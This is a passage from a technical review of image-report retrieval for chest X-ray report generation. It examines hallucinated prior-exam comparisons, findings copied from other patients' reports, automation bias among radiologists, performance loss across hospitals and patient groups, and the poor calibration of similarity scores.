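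Which mismatches matter also depends on the reason for the search. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, point out that a doctor making a diagnosis needs cases with the same kind of lesion, while a doctor monitoring treatment needs cases that changed in the same way. Current systems combine both kinds of similarity in one embedding, and the user can't choose between them.

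### Comparisons with X-rays that don't exist

Researchers have studied false comparisons more than any other mismatch between a retrieved report and the new patient. Ramesh and colleagues listed 18 keywords that radiologists use to refer to earlier examinations, including "unchanged", "stable" and "interval". At least one keyword appeared in 173,822 MIMIC-CXR reports (76.3%). At that rate, at least one of three randomly chosen reports would contain a keyword about 99% of the time. The true number of reports with comparisons is somewhat lower, because the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine".

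A false comparison can also hide the patient's current condition. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "cardiac size is unchanged", which leaves open whether the heart is enlarged.

Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons from the data. They edited 103 reports by hand and used about 80% of them to train a language model, GILBERT, to mark each word as "keep" or "remove". On the remaining reports, GILBERT reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for a method that rewrote sentences with GPT-3. When they ran it over 226,759 reports, the number of keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. These totals include only 58,213 uses of "change", but the earlier count found the word in 105,244 reports, so the two counts may cover different parts of the reports.

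Deleting words can't restore what the radiologist left out. Removing the comparison from "heart size is stable" leaves no information about the heart. Deletion can also change the meaning. In one report, a radiologist wrote that a finding might reflect earlier radiation treatment, though a recurrence of cancer was possible. GILBERT deleted the harmless explanation and kept the warning that malignancy "cannot be excluded".

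Ramesh and colleagues used the cleaned reports to train CXR-ReDonE, a version of CXR-RePaiR with a newer image-text model. A radiologist and two medical students removed the comparisons from the reports for 2,192 test images. Whole-report retrieval scored slightly better after training on the cleaned reports than on the originals. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.0895 to 0.0925, and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, rose from 0.208 to 0.216. Some of that gain could come from returning text without comparisons, since the reference reports had none either.

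One of their examples shows errors that remain after the cleaning. The patient had a catheter that ended in the middle of the right atrium, a chamber of the heart. The report that CXR-ReDonE retrieved placed the tip at the cavoatrial junction, where the vein enters that chamber, and mentioned a feeding tube that the radiologist had not. Ramesh and colleagues call these reports "diagnostically accurate", but a doctor deciding whether to pull the catheter back would get the wrong answer from this one.

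Banerjee and colleagues worked on a model that writes reports word by word. It had learned from MIMIC-CXR, so it too referred to examinations it had never received. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. GPT-4 edited 19,806 reports to remove comparisons. The edited report *y<sub>w</sub>* was the preferred answer and the original *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. The loss is

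$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[f_\theta(y_w)-f_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[f_\theta(y_l)-f_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the log-probability that the model in training gives a report, *f*<sub>ref</sub> is the same quantity for the model before this training, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the edited report over the original. Most lines are correct and identical in both reports, but the standard loss still penalizes them in the original. Banerjee and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-probabilities of lines without comparisons by a factor γ. At γ = 1 every line counts fully, and at γ = 0 only the lines with comparisons count.

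| Model | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with at least one | Reports with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

Software counted keywords in 1,383 reports for the two middle columns. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology resident checked 33 studies. The model with the fewest comparisons had a significant error in 28 of its 33 reports, compared with 21 for the original model. Banerjee and colleagues call its accuracy slightly worse, which seems too mild even for such a small sample.

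They also conclude that cleaner data alone doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports hardly reduced the comparisons. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons from those reports. The edited training reports still contained an average of 1.17 such lines each, and the fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, so it may just have imitated its training data.

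Newer models still make these comparisons. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives several examples from Google's medical model MedGemma-4B. One report describes an "interval increase in bilateral pleural effusions", though the model had no access to an earlier study. The examples don't show how often this happens. Clinical notes in the prompt are another cause, according to *CCD* (2025), because they may mention earlier X-rays or a lateral view when the model receives only one frontal image.

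Developers of retrieval systems now either remove comparisons from the stored text, as in RA-RRG, or supply the patient's earlier X-rays, as in STAR3. Removing comparisons is safer when the patient has no earlier study. But when a patient in intensive care has an X-ray every day, the doctor may mainly want to know what has changed since yesterday. Spada and colleagues propose searching for whole sequences of examinations that developed in a similar way. This would require archives with far better follow-up data than most public collections have.

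### How another patient's findings enter a draft

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model can copy details from a retrieved report that don't fit the current patient. In *Improving Medical Multi-modal Contrastive Learning with Expert Annotations*, Kumar and Marttinen (2024) train a medical CLIP model and use retrieval with a language model that they did not train on medical data. A language model that receives only text cannot check the retrieved reports against the patient's X-ray.

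Idoko and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to retrieve three reports per patient from a gallery of 400 studies. They gave these reports and the patient's X-ray to LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images. Retrieval doubled the F1 score for findings from 0.20 to 0.40, and in 55 of 100 studies the draft included a correct finding that the model had missed from the image alone. But even with the X-ray, the model copied from the retrieved reports, and most drafts gained an unsupported finding that appeared in them.

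Some of that overlap could be coincidence, since three full reports mention many findings. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues checked the drafts written without retrieval against the reports the model would have received. In 18% of these drafts, an unsupported finding also appeared in those reports, compared with 76% of the drafts written with retrieval. When the researchers deliberately supplied reports with the wrong diseases, the share rose from 76% to 98% and the F1 score fell to 0.04.

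The model often copied whole phrases from the retrieved reports. In 95% of the drafts, at least eight consecutive words appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own. The longest copied passage was 17 words in a typical draft and 70 words overall. Copied text included "right breast is absent" and "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT", which includes both another patient's history and a comparison with an earlier scan.

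The risk of error was especially high for patients with normal X-rays. For 24 of the 28 patients whose reports had no labelled abnormality, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormal X-ray. For 15 of them, the closest report did. Idoko and colleagues think that BiomedCLIP's embeddings reflect anatomy and the way the X-ray was taken more than disease. A larger gallery might offer better matches, and a model trained for radiology might copy less from the retrieved reports. But accurate reports about other patients caused these errors without any attacker tampering with the gallery.

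Training a model to use retrieved reports doesn't guarantee a benefit. Han and colleagues built a report generator for the Open-I collection that finds the most similar X-ray with MedCLIP's image encoder and uses the attached report. They measured the overlap in wording with the radiologist's report:

| Version | BLEU-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.396 | 0.164 |
| With MedCLIP's image encoder | 0.481 | 0.196 |
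| With the image encoder and a retrieved report | 0.469 | 0.194 |

All six scores fell slightly when the researchers added retrieval. They suspect "errors or redundancies" in the retrieved reports but did not count any. The drops are small enough to be chance, and such scores are a poor guide to clinical accuracy. The result is weak evidence that retrieval did harm, but it does not support the idea that an extra human-written report improves a draft.

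Zhang and colleagues describe one remedy, FactMM-RAG, which trains the search on pairs of reports whose extracted findings agree. This should bring back fewer wrong findings, but even when two patients' findings agree, one patient's history or follow-up plan may not suit the other.

Some systems use retrieved cases to correct a draft. In *MARCH* (2026), a system for CT reports, one component writes a draft, another retrieves three similar cases, and a third revises the draft by "validating findings and resolving inconsistencies". In the paper's formula, the third component receives the draft and the retrieved reports but not the scan. If the draft correctly describes an unusual finding, the other patients' reports may make it look like a mistake.

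A draft can copy "right breast is absent" word for word from a retrieved report, cite that report correctly, and still be wrong about the new patient. To catch the error, a reader has to notice the claim, realize that it came from another patient's report, and check it against the new patient's X-ray or record. A rule that blocks weak matches might stop some of these drafts before anyone reads them, but readers would still have to catch the rest.

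### Do similar cases help radiologists?

Most of the reader studies concern interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs and are hard to tell apart on CT. All the studies described here used image-only search without a medical CLIP model, and readers received similar cases with diagnoses rather than a report they could adopt. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about the systems in this report.

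*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software from Siemens. Readers marked a suspicious area on a CT scan and received similar scans with their diagnoses. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype from the company contextflow that works similarly. *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) showed readers the three most similar scans and their diagnoses.

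| Study | Readers | Scans | Correct without search | Correct with search | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 14 | 35.7% | 46.4% | 166 s to 145 s |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | 108 | 44.9% | 46.7% | 279 s to 222 s |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 readers | 80 | 46.1% | 60.9% | – |

The figures for Böttcher and colleagues compare readings of the same 14 scans, six weeks apart. One resident went from five correct diagnoses to eight, and the other stayed at five. With so few readings, neither the gain in accuracy nor the reduction in total time was statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but that compares different patients.

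The Siemens software also never returned a normal scan, so if a reader marked an area on a healthy patient's CT, every suggestion was a disease. In 16 of 61 searches, the top result shared no disease pattern with the marked area. Böttcher and colleagues do not report how often readers misdiagnosed those cases, which would have shown whether the readers noticed the mismatch.

In the study by Röhrich and colleagues, two radiologists read each scan without the search tool, and two others read it about a year later with the tool available. The main accuracy figures in the abstract, 34.7% and 42.2%, cover only the readings in which someone looked up information. Across all readings, accuracy barely changed. The reported 31.3% reduction in reading time comes from a statistical model, while the simple averages fell by 20%. Readings in which radiologists looked nothing up also became faster, falling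 from 186 to 115 seconds, so an extra year of experience may explain part of the reduction. These readings may also have become faster because radiologists used the tool for the harder scans and read the easier ones without it.

Choe and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of a benefit. Agreement between readers rose from 0.32 without the search results to 0.47 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their database contained only four diseases, and every test patient had one of them, so the study didn't test searches for a condition missing from the database. Readers also read all the scans without help first and then again two weeks later with the search results, so familiarity with the scans could have contributed to the improvement.

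Three novices in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* improved far more, from 18%, 28% and 44% correct to 84%, 82% and 90%. Their software included a textbook and let them narrow the results by clinical details, so the similar images were only part of the help. Spada and colleagues list two further studies from 2025 in which results improved after retrieval. One involved nine readers and a single pattern of lung scarring. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues) involved 36 radiologists and MRI scans.

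These results are encouraging for similar-case search, but the diagnoses were more reliable than those in an ordinary hospital archive. Choe and colleagues included only patients whose diagnosis a team of specialists had confirmed. Spada and colleagues warn that without a reliable diagnosis, even the most similar case can mislead. In a gallery built from routine chest X-ray reports, most images have only one radiologist's reading, with no later confirmation.

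### Do they notice when the help is wrong?

Experiments on automation bias address this more directly, although none of those below used retrieval. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, then reconsidered after seeing an AI result. Some kept their rating and changed only their confidence, mainly because, they said, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

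*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans. On ten of the scans, software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Each reader saw every scan twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The false marks made readers more likely to suspect an aneurysm, and inexperienced readers also recommended more intensive follow-up.

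In a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong advice misled even very experienced readers. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly was:

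| Readers' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. The researchers in both experiments also encouraged trust at the start, and a radiologist who has seen a tool fail may be more careful. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes the opposite risk, that readers sometimes reject an algorithm's information. They would then ignore good matches along with bad ones.

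The results are still evidence against the human-text view's expectation that readers will usually notice a report that doesn't fit. Readers in these experiments judged one rating or one mark at a time, with the image in front of them. A retrieved report may be harder to check, because it can contain eight claims, most of them plausible, in a colleague's fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text could strengthen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

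Such a test would have to score each line of the report separately. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts a resident's answer as automation bias when it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That works for a single rating, but a radiologist given a whole report might correct an error about which side is affected and leave in a false recommendation. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) offers a workable design, in which three radiologists reported the same 50 MIMIC-CXR images with and without AI help. Researchers could repeat it with retrieved reports that contain statements known not to fit the patient.

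The radiologists would also need each patient's record. Experienced radiologists can see that a patient has no catheter, but even they need the record to check phrases like "known lymphoma" or "decreased since the prior study". A radiologist who trusts the draft has little reason to open the record.

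## Does performance hold across hospitals, scanners and patient groups?

Performance usually falls when a model is tested on X-rays from a new hospital or patient group, and it falls far more for some models than for others. Most of the evidence comes from classification, where a model predicts whether an X-ray shows a disease. Few studies have tested retrieval at a new hospital. No published study appears to measure image-report retrieval separately for women and men, or for patients of different races.

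### How a shortcut distorts a search

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A new hospital may have another make of scanner, sicker patients or radiologists who write in a different style. The X-ray projection can differ too. If a patient can stand, radiographers usually send the beam from back to front. For a patient in bed, they use a portable machine and send the beam from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

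Such differences do most harm when a model has learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't part of the disease. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. A text marker such as "PORTABLE" at the edge of the film can indicate that the patient is in intensive care, and so more likely to have edema or an effusion. These cues help a model match images to reports at the hospital that supplied its training data, so using them raises its score on an ordinary test there.

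If a model relies on chest drains to recognize pneumothorax, a search for "pneumothorax" will favor images of patients who have already been treated, including some whose lungs have re-expanded. Images of patients with an untreated pneumothorax will rank lower, although these patients are in more danger.

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours that 18 public image models, including BiomedCLIP, found for each of 2,500 chest X-rays. On average, two models shared only 9.1% of these neighbours. Their agreement depended more on an X-ray's source dataset and view than on its findings. Two radiologists also judged which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance. These results give little reason to trust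 that close embeddings mean similar disease, though they don't prove that any one model groups X-rays by hospital.

### A change of hospital

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tested classification and retrieval on X-rays from new sources. For classification, they trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on the US collection ChestXray14 and tested it on CheXpert images from Stanford, using seven findings that both collections label. The network pretrained on labelled everyday photographs had an AUC on CheXpert of 0.82 with only the final layer trained and 0.85 with the last block trained as well. Pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays, by a method called BYOL, gave 0.87 and 0.88.

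Early exposure to chest X-rays therefore seems to help. But the researchers give no matching AUC for ChestXray14 images, so these figures don't show how much the change of hospital reduced performance. They also had only one value for each setting and don't claim statistical significance. Another method, which trains the network to make an image's source harder to detect, raised the AUC at first but lowered it as this training goal was given more weight.

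For retrieval, they trained image and text encoders on PadChest, the Spanish collection, with two kinds of text: short English phrases built from labels, and GPT-4 translations of the reports. They then looked for each image's own entry among 15,000 from PadChest and among 6,800 from Open-I. Exact-pair recall, in percent, was:

| Gallery | Image encoder's first training | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
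|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Random ranking | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| PadChest | Everyday photographs | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| PadChest | BYOL | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| PadChest | CLIP training on Open-I | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Open-I | Random ranking | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.147 |
| Open-I | Everyday photographs | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Open-I | BYOL | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Recall@10 was more than three times chance on PadChest and about one and a half times chance on Open-I. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that exact-pair matching learned on PadChest does not transfer strongly. But the models hardly worked even on PadChest, where the right entry reached the top ten for about one query in 400, so these results don't show how much performance a better model would lose. Many PadChest entries also share the same phrase, so some entries counted as misses may have been equally good matches.

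The paper's own figures are also inconsistent. A supplementary table gives a Recall@10 of 1.3%, about nine times chance, for an Open-I gallery of the same size. The supplement also reports a mean AUC of 0.56 on CheXpert for CheXzero, a CLIP model trained on MIMIC-CXR. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for CheXzero on three findings in CheXpert's test set. The findings and labels differ, but a gap this large suggests that Bouaziz and colleagues' set-up handled existing models badly.

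They also tested whether the embeddings reveal where an image came from. Open-I has no hospital labels, so they used image folder names as a stand-in. A linear classifier could identify the folder from the frozen image encoder's embeddings. They tried three ways of removing this information and found a trade-off with diagnostic performance. The method that removed the most information also reduced performance the most.

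Information that a classifier can recover from embeddings doesn't necessarily have much effect on search results. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and one of its numbers is 0.1 for hospital A and -0.1 for hospital B. A linear classifier can identify the hospital perfectly from that number. But the number adds only 0.01 to the cosine similarity of two items from the same hospital and subtracts 0.01 for two from different hospitals. This difference of 0.02 can reorder only results whose scores would otherwise differ by less than 0.02. It could still matter in a gallery where many items have similar scores, since MedCLIP's loss, as printed, separates matching from non-matching texts by only about 0.07.

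A classifier may also infer the hospital from the disease. If one hospital treats far more lung cancer, a tumour makes it more likely that an image came from there, but a search should still use the tumour. To show that a search relies on a shortcut, researchers would have to change the cue while keeping the disease the same, for example by erasing a text marker, and check whether the results change.

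Pathologists have a measure that comes closer to this. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) takes each image's 50 nearest neighbours and divides the number that share its biological class by the number that share its hospital. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1:

$$RI=\frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i+OS_i)}$$

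For image *i*, *SO* is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and *OS* is the number with another class from the same hospital. If a search for patients similar to one with an effusion returns three effusions from other hospitals, five patients without an effusion from the same hospital, and two effusions from the same hospital, the index is 3/(3 + 5), or 0.375. The hospital therefore has more influence than the disease. The same method would work for chest drains or projections if the gallery holds enough patients of both kinds.

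### Damaged images and younger patients

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on pneumonia X-rays with seven kinds of added damage, including noise, motion blur and changed contrast, each at five levels. For each kind, they divided a model's total error by that of general CLIP on the same images and multiplied by 100. A score above 100 is therefore worse than general CLIP. They drew the images from two benchmark collections, MediMeta and MedMNIST:

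| Model | MediMeta, clean | MediMeta, damaged | MedMNIST, clean | MedMNIST, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 94.4 | 97.3 | 45.4 | 89.7 |
| BiomedCLIP | 100.0 | 98.4 | 108.4 | 114.7 |
| BiomedCLIP, tuned on clean images | 62.6 | 78.0 | 29.7 | 61.0 |

On clean MedMNIST images, MedCLIP made fewer than half as many errors as general CLIP. But it made 9% more errors than general CLIP on images with motion blur, and 13% more on images with changed contrast. A hospital that tested MedCLIP only on clean images would not have expected it to do worse than general CLIP.

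Elallaf and colleagues tested retrieval on damaged MIMIC-CXR images. On clean images, their model, MedProbCLIP, ranked the right report in the top five for 46.9% of queries, compared with 41.7% for CXR-CLIP trained in the same way. Noise reduced recall the most, and even mild noise reduced it substantially for every model. MedProbCLIP usually kept the largest share of its recall, but at some levels of blur other models kept more. Elallaf and colleagues attribute those cases to unstable rankings rather than robustness, but they don't apply the same reasoning when MedProbCLIP does better. Their results, like those of the test that covered parts of the X-ray, don't show what was retrieved in place of the right report.

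Age makes a larger difference than most of this damage. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, took the image encoders of several models, trained them to recognise five labels on adult X-rays from Vietnam, and tested them on adults and children. Average AUC, as a percentage, was:

| Image encoder | Part trained on adults | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Final layer | 92.0 | 79.3 |
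| MedCLIP | Whole encoder | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | Final layer | 85.4 | 75.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | Whole encoder | 86.0 | 71.8 |
| BioViL-T | Final layer | 80.7 | 39.2 |
| BioViL-T | Whole encoder | 87.9 | 68.2 |

With only its final layer trained, BioViL-T did worse than random guessing on children's X-rays, which could not have been predicted from its score on adults. The cause could be age, but it could also be differences in equipment or labelling, because the children's X-rays came from another dataset. Some findings were also rare in children, which makes the averages less certain.

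### Which patients the models miss

Yang and colleagues studied CheXzero on five collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestXray14, PadChest and the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. They found similar results for a second model, KAD. They use "underdiagnosis" to mean that the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. This is a false negative for a disease label and a false positive for the label "no finding".

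On CheXpert's 666 test images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did. The gap between white men and Black women was the most pronounced. Yang and colleagues report p-values as low as 10<sup>-206</sup> for these comparisons. Values that small probably come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and they don't show how well the result would hold for new patients. If the test set has the same racial mix as the full collection, it contains about 36 images of Black patients, including about 15 of Black women.

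MIMIC-CXR covers far more patients and includes 55,611 images of Black patients. On this dataset, CheXzero wrongly assigned "no finding" more often to women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. It was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. CheXzero had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, and software extracted the labels, but the same pattern appeared on CheXpert, ChestXray14 and VinDr-CXR.

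Yang and colleagues looked at 48 findings that CheXzero recognised fairly well on PadChest. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them, including a difference of 24.1 points for multiple nodules. It differed between the youngest adults and patients over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of them. Some of these figures depend on few patients. For example, the collection had only 102 images with multiple nodules.

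Yang and colleagues suggest demographic information in the embeddings as a possible cause of the gap in underdiagnosis. On 480 MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers from each group, a linear classifier recognised female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists identified race little better than chance. The embeddings may also encode support devices, and disease rates differ between groups. But being able to recover race from the embeddings does not prove that the model relies on it, and the same is true of hospital. Groups with more underdiagnosis also had less overdiagnosis, which suggests that part of the gap comes from using one cut-off for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

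Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *AdFair-CLIP*, also found performance gaps by race and gender in MedCLIP, CXR-CLIP and GLoRIA, using 450 CheXpert images with balanced numbers of Black, white and Asian patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that an ordinary image classifier, which doesn't learn from radiology reports, also did better on men than on women in three public collections.

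### How the gap could reach retrieval

All these results concern classification, but CheXzero classifies X-rays in much the same way that a search ranks results. It compares each X-ray with "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". If young women's X-rays lie too close to the negative sentence, a search with such an X-ray will tend to rank normal reports above abnormal ones. A text search for "pneumonia" would also rank these women's X-rays too low.

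Some performance gaps would affect only one direction of search. If a certain patient's X-ray scores 0.05 lower with every report, using it to search for reports still returns them in the same order. But in a text search for X-rays, the lower score means that it can rank below other patients' images it would otherwise have beaten.

The make-up of the gallery can cause errors even if the encoder treats all patients alike. AR-RRG, for example, uses the share of similar past patients with a disease as evidence that the new patient has it. Let *π* be the share of the whole gallery with an effusion, and suppose X-rays like the new one are *L* times as common among patients with an effusion as among the rest. The expected share among the similar patients is

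$$p=\frac{L\pi}{L\pi+1-\pi}$$

For an ambiguous X-ray with *L* = 2, *p* is 0.57 if the gallery comes from intensive care and 40% of its patients have an effusion, but 0.10 if it comes from an outpatient clinic and 5% do. When a hospital searches another hospital's archive, the results therefore depend on the other hospital's disease rates.

Some patient groups are almost absent from the gallery. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, MIMIC-CXR contained no one under 18 and CheXpert had 103 images from that age group, so a child's X-ray would retrieve adults' reports. Small galleries also contain few reports from minority groups. In a gallery of 400 reports, a group that makes up 5% of patients would have 20, and a finding that affects one patient in 20 would appear in about one of them.

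Report wording could also be a source of bias. If radiologists describe the same finding more briefly or more tentatively in one group, the text encoder may place those reports further from a plain query. Some indirect evidence that text contributes comes from Yi and colleagues, who reduced the racial gap more by removing demographic information from both image and text features than from image features alone. Explicit demographic words may matter less. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that removing them from the training reports, or adding a demographic sentence, changed a model's nearest neighbours about as much as changing the random seed.

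No study measures how much any of these routes contributes to errors in radiology retrieval. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) comes close because it tests both image search and differences between patient groups, but it compares the groups on BI-RADS ratings, not search results. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports accuracy by sex, age and race for a system that retrieves text from clinical records, but describes the comparison as severely underpowered.

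### What the proposed remedies achieve

Local fine-tuning has the best results so far, but only in classification. Imam and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of BiomedCLIP's parameters on 10% of each collection's clean training images. On damaged chest X-rays, the model's error relative to general CLIP fell from 98.4 to 78.0 in MediMeta and from 114.7 to 61.0 in MedMNIST. Much of this improvement may come from learning the pneumonia task, since the test images came from the same collections. The tuned model still did worse than general CLIP on MedMNIST images with Gaussian noise.

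Fine-tuning can also improve performance for most patients while worsening it for a minority. When Inácio and colleagues trained MedCLIP's whole image encoder on adults, rather than only a final layer, average precision rose from 64.0 to 70.3 for adults and fell from 35.3 to 25.8 for children. A hospital that treats mostly adults could miss this decline because its overall score could still improve. Retraining can also replace most of the search results. After Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained small image encoders on MIMIC-CXR images and reports, only 6.5% of the nearest neighbours matched those from the model they had started from. This was much heavier training than a typical local adjustment, but it shows why a hospital has to re-embed its gallery and repeat its tests after an update.

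Another option, tested by Yi and colleagues, is to add a network that predicts race or gender from the encoders' features and train the encoders to make those predictions fail. The largest racial difference in true- or false-positive rates fell from 15.8 to 6.0 percentage points. When the encoders were trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on Stanford patients, it fell only from 11.7 to 8.2. Both results are uncertain because they are based on 450 images, or about 30 for each combination of the five diseases and three races.

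The closest evidence on balanced galleries comes from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*. They gave a general-purpose model eight labelled examples with each new eye image and asked it to recognise glaucoma. Choosing the most similar examples produced a gap of 65.9 points between the most and least represented racial groups, compared with 67.3 for random choice. The imbalance therefore came from the collection, not the similarity search.

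Li and colleagues then selected examples with balanced groups and diagnoses. The average accuracy gap across gender, race and ethnicity fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points, but the racial gap rose from 4.2 to 7.1. Another table in the paper lists the main table's gender and race gaps for similarity search as those of the balanced method, so even the direction of the racial effect is unclear. In radiology, balancing a gallery by diagnosis, with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, also raises *π*, which makes a healthy patient's X-ray more likely to retrieve an abnormal report.

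Testing by subgroup would show which of these remedies a hospital needs. Open-I has no public data on age, sex or race, so it can't be used for this. MIMIC-CXR can be used because its patients can be linked to their hospital records. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) did this and obtained sex and age for 94.6% of them and race for 79.0%.

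Each group would need about 385 patients for a test to detect a fall in Recall@5 from 50% to 40% with the usual 80% power. The 994 reports used by Deanda and colleagues probably include about 155 from Black patients. Small tests can easily give false reassurance. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no statistically significant differences by sex, age or race for a model that writes reports, and interprets this as equitable performance. Yet the model's average score was 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women (higher is better).

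Exact-pair recall, which measures how often a model retrieves the original report for an image, would be misleading for comparing groups because it depends on how distinctive each group's reports are. Young patients often have normal X-rays and nearly identical reports, so their original reports are harder to find than those of patients with several devices. A fair test would compare patients with the same findings and check whether the retrieved reports describe those findings correctly.

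## Can the system tell when its best match is wrong?

The system can tell only to a limited extent when its best match is wrong. Some medical retrieval systems attach a confidence level to each match, and one does not write a draft when its best match scores too low. But most of their tests measure whether the model finds the query's own report, and none shows that low confidence identifies reports that are false for the patient.

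### Why a high score doesn't mean a correct match

A search always returns a fixed number of results, so some report will have the highest score even when the query is a photograph of a dog or an X-ray of a condition that no stored report describes. *Risk Controlled Image Retrieval* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a list of the best candidates doesn't show how reliable they are.

Cosine similarity doesn't reliably show whether the best match is correct, because training never ties its value to a rate of correct answers. The InfoNCE loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. If a gallery holds two reports that score 0.80 and 0.70, a softmax with a temperature of 0.07 gives the first report a probability of 81%. It gives the same 81% if the scores are 0.30 and 0.20 and neither report fits.

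Another problem with a fixed cut-off on the raw score is that typical scores vary between models and types of search. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports an average similarity of 0.311 between images and their own captions in ImageBind, a general model for several kinds of media. In Samanta's image-to-image search of chest X-rays, the best match scored 0.980 on average.

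In *CONRep*, Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2026) try to cancel such shifts. They take BiomedCLIP's score for "a chest X-ray of a person with" a condition, subtract its score for the same phrase using "without", and convert the difference to a probability with the logistic function. But the scores are cosines, which can differ by at most 2, so this probability always lies between 12% and 88%, and a difference of 0.05 gives 51%. It can still rank cases by how likely a finding is, but users shouldn't read it as the chance that the finding is present.

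### Reports that match too many X-rays

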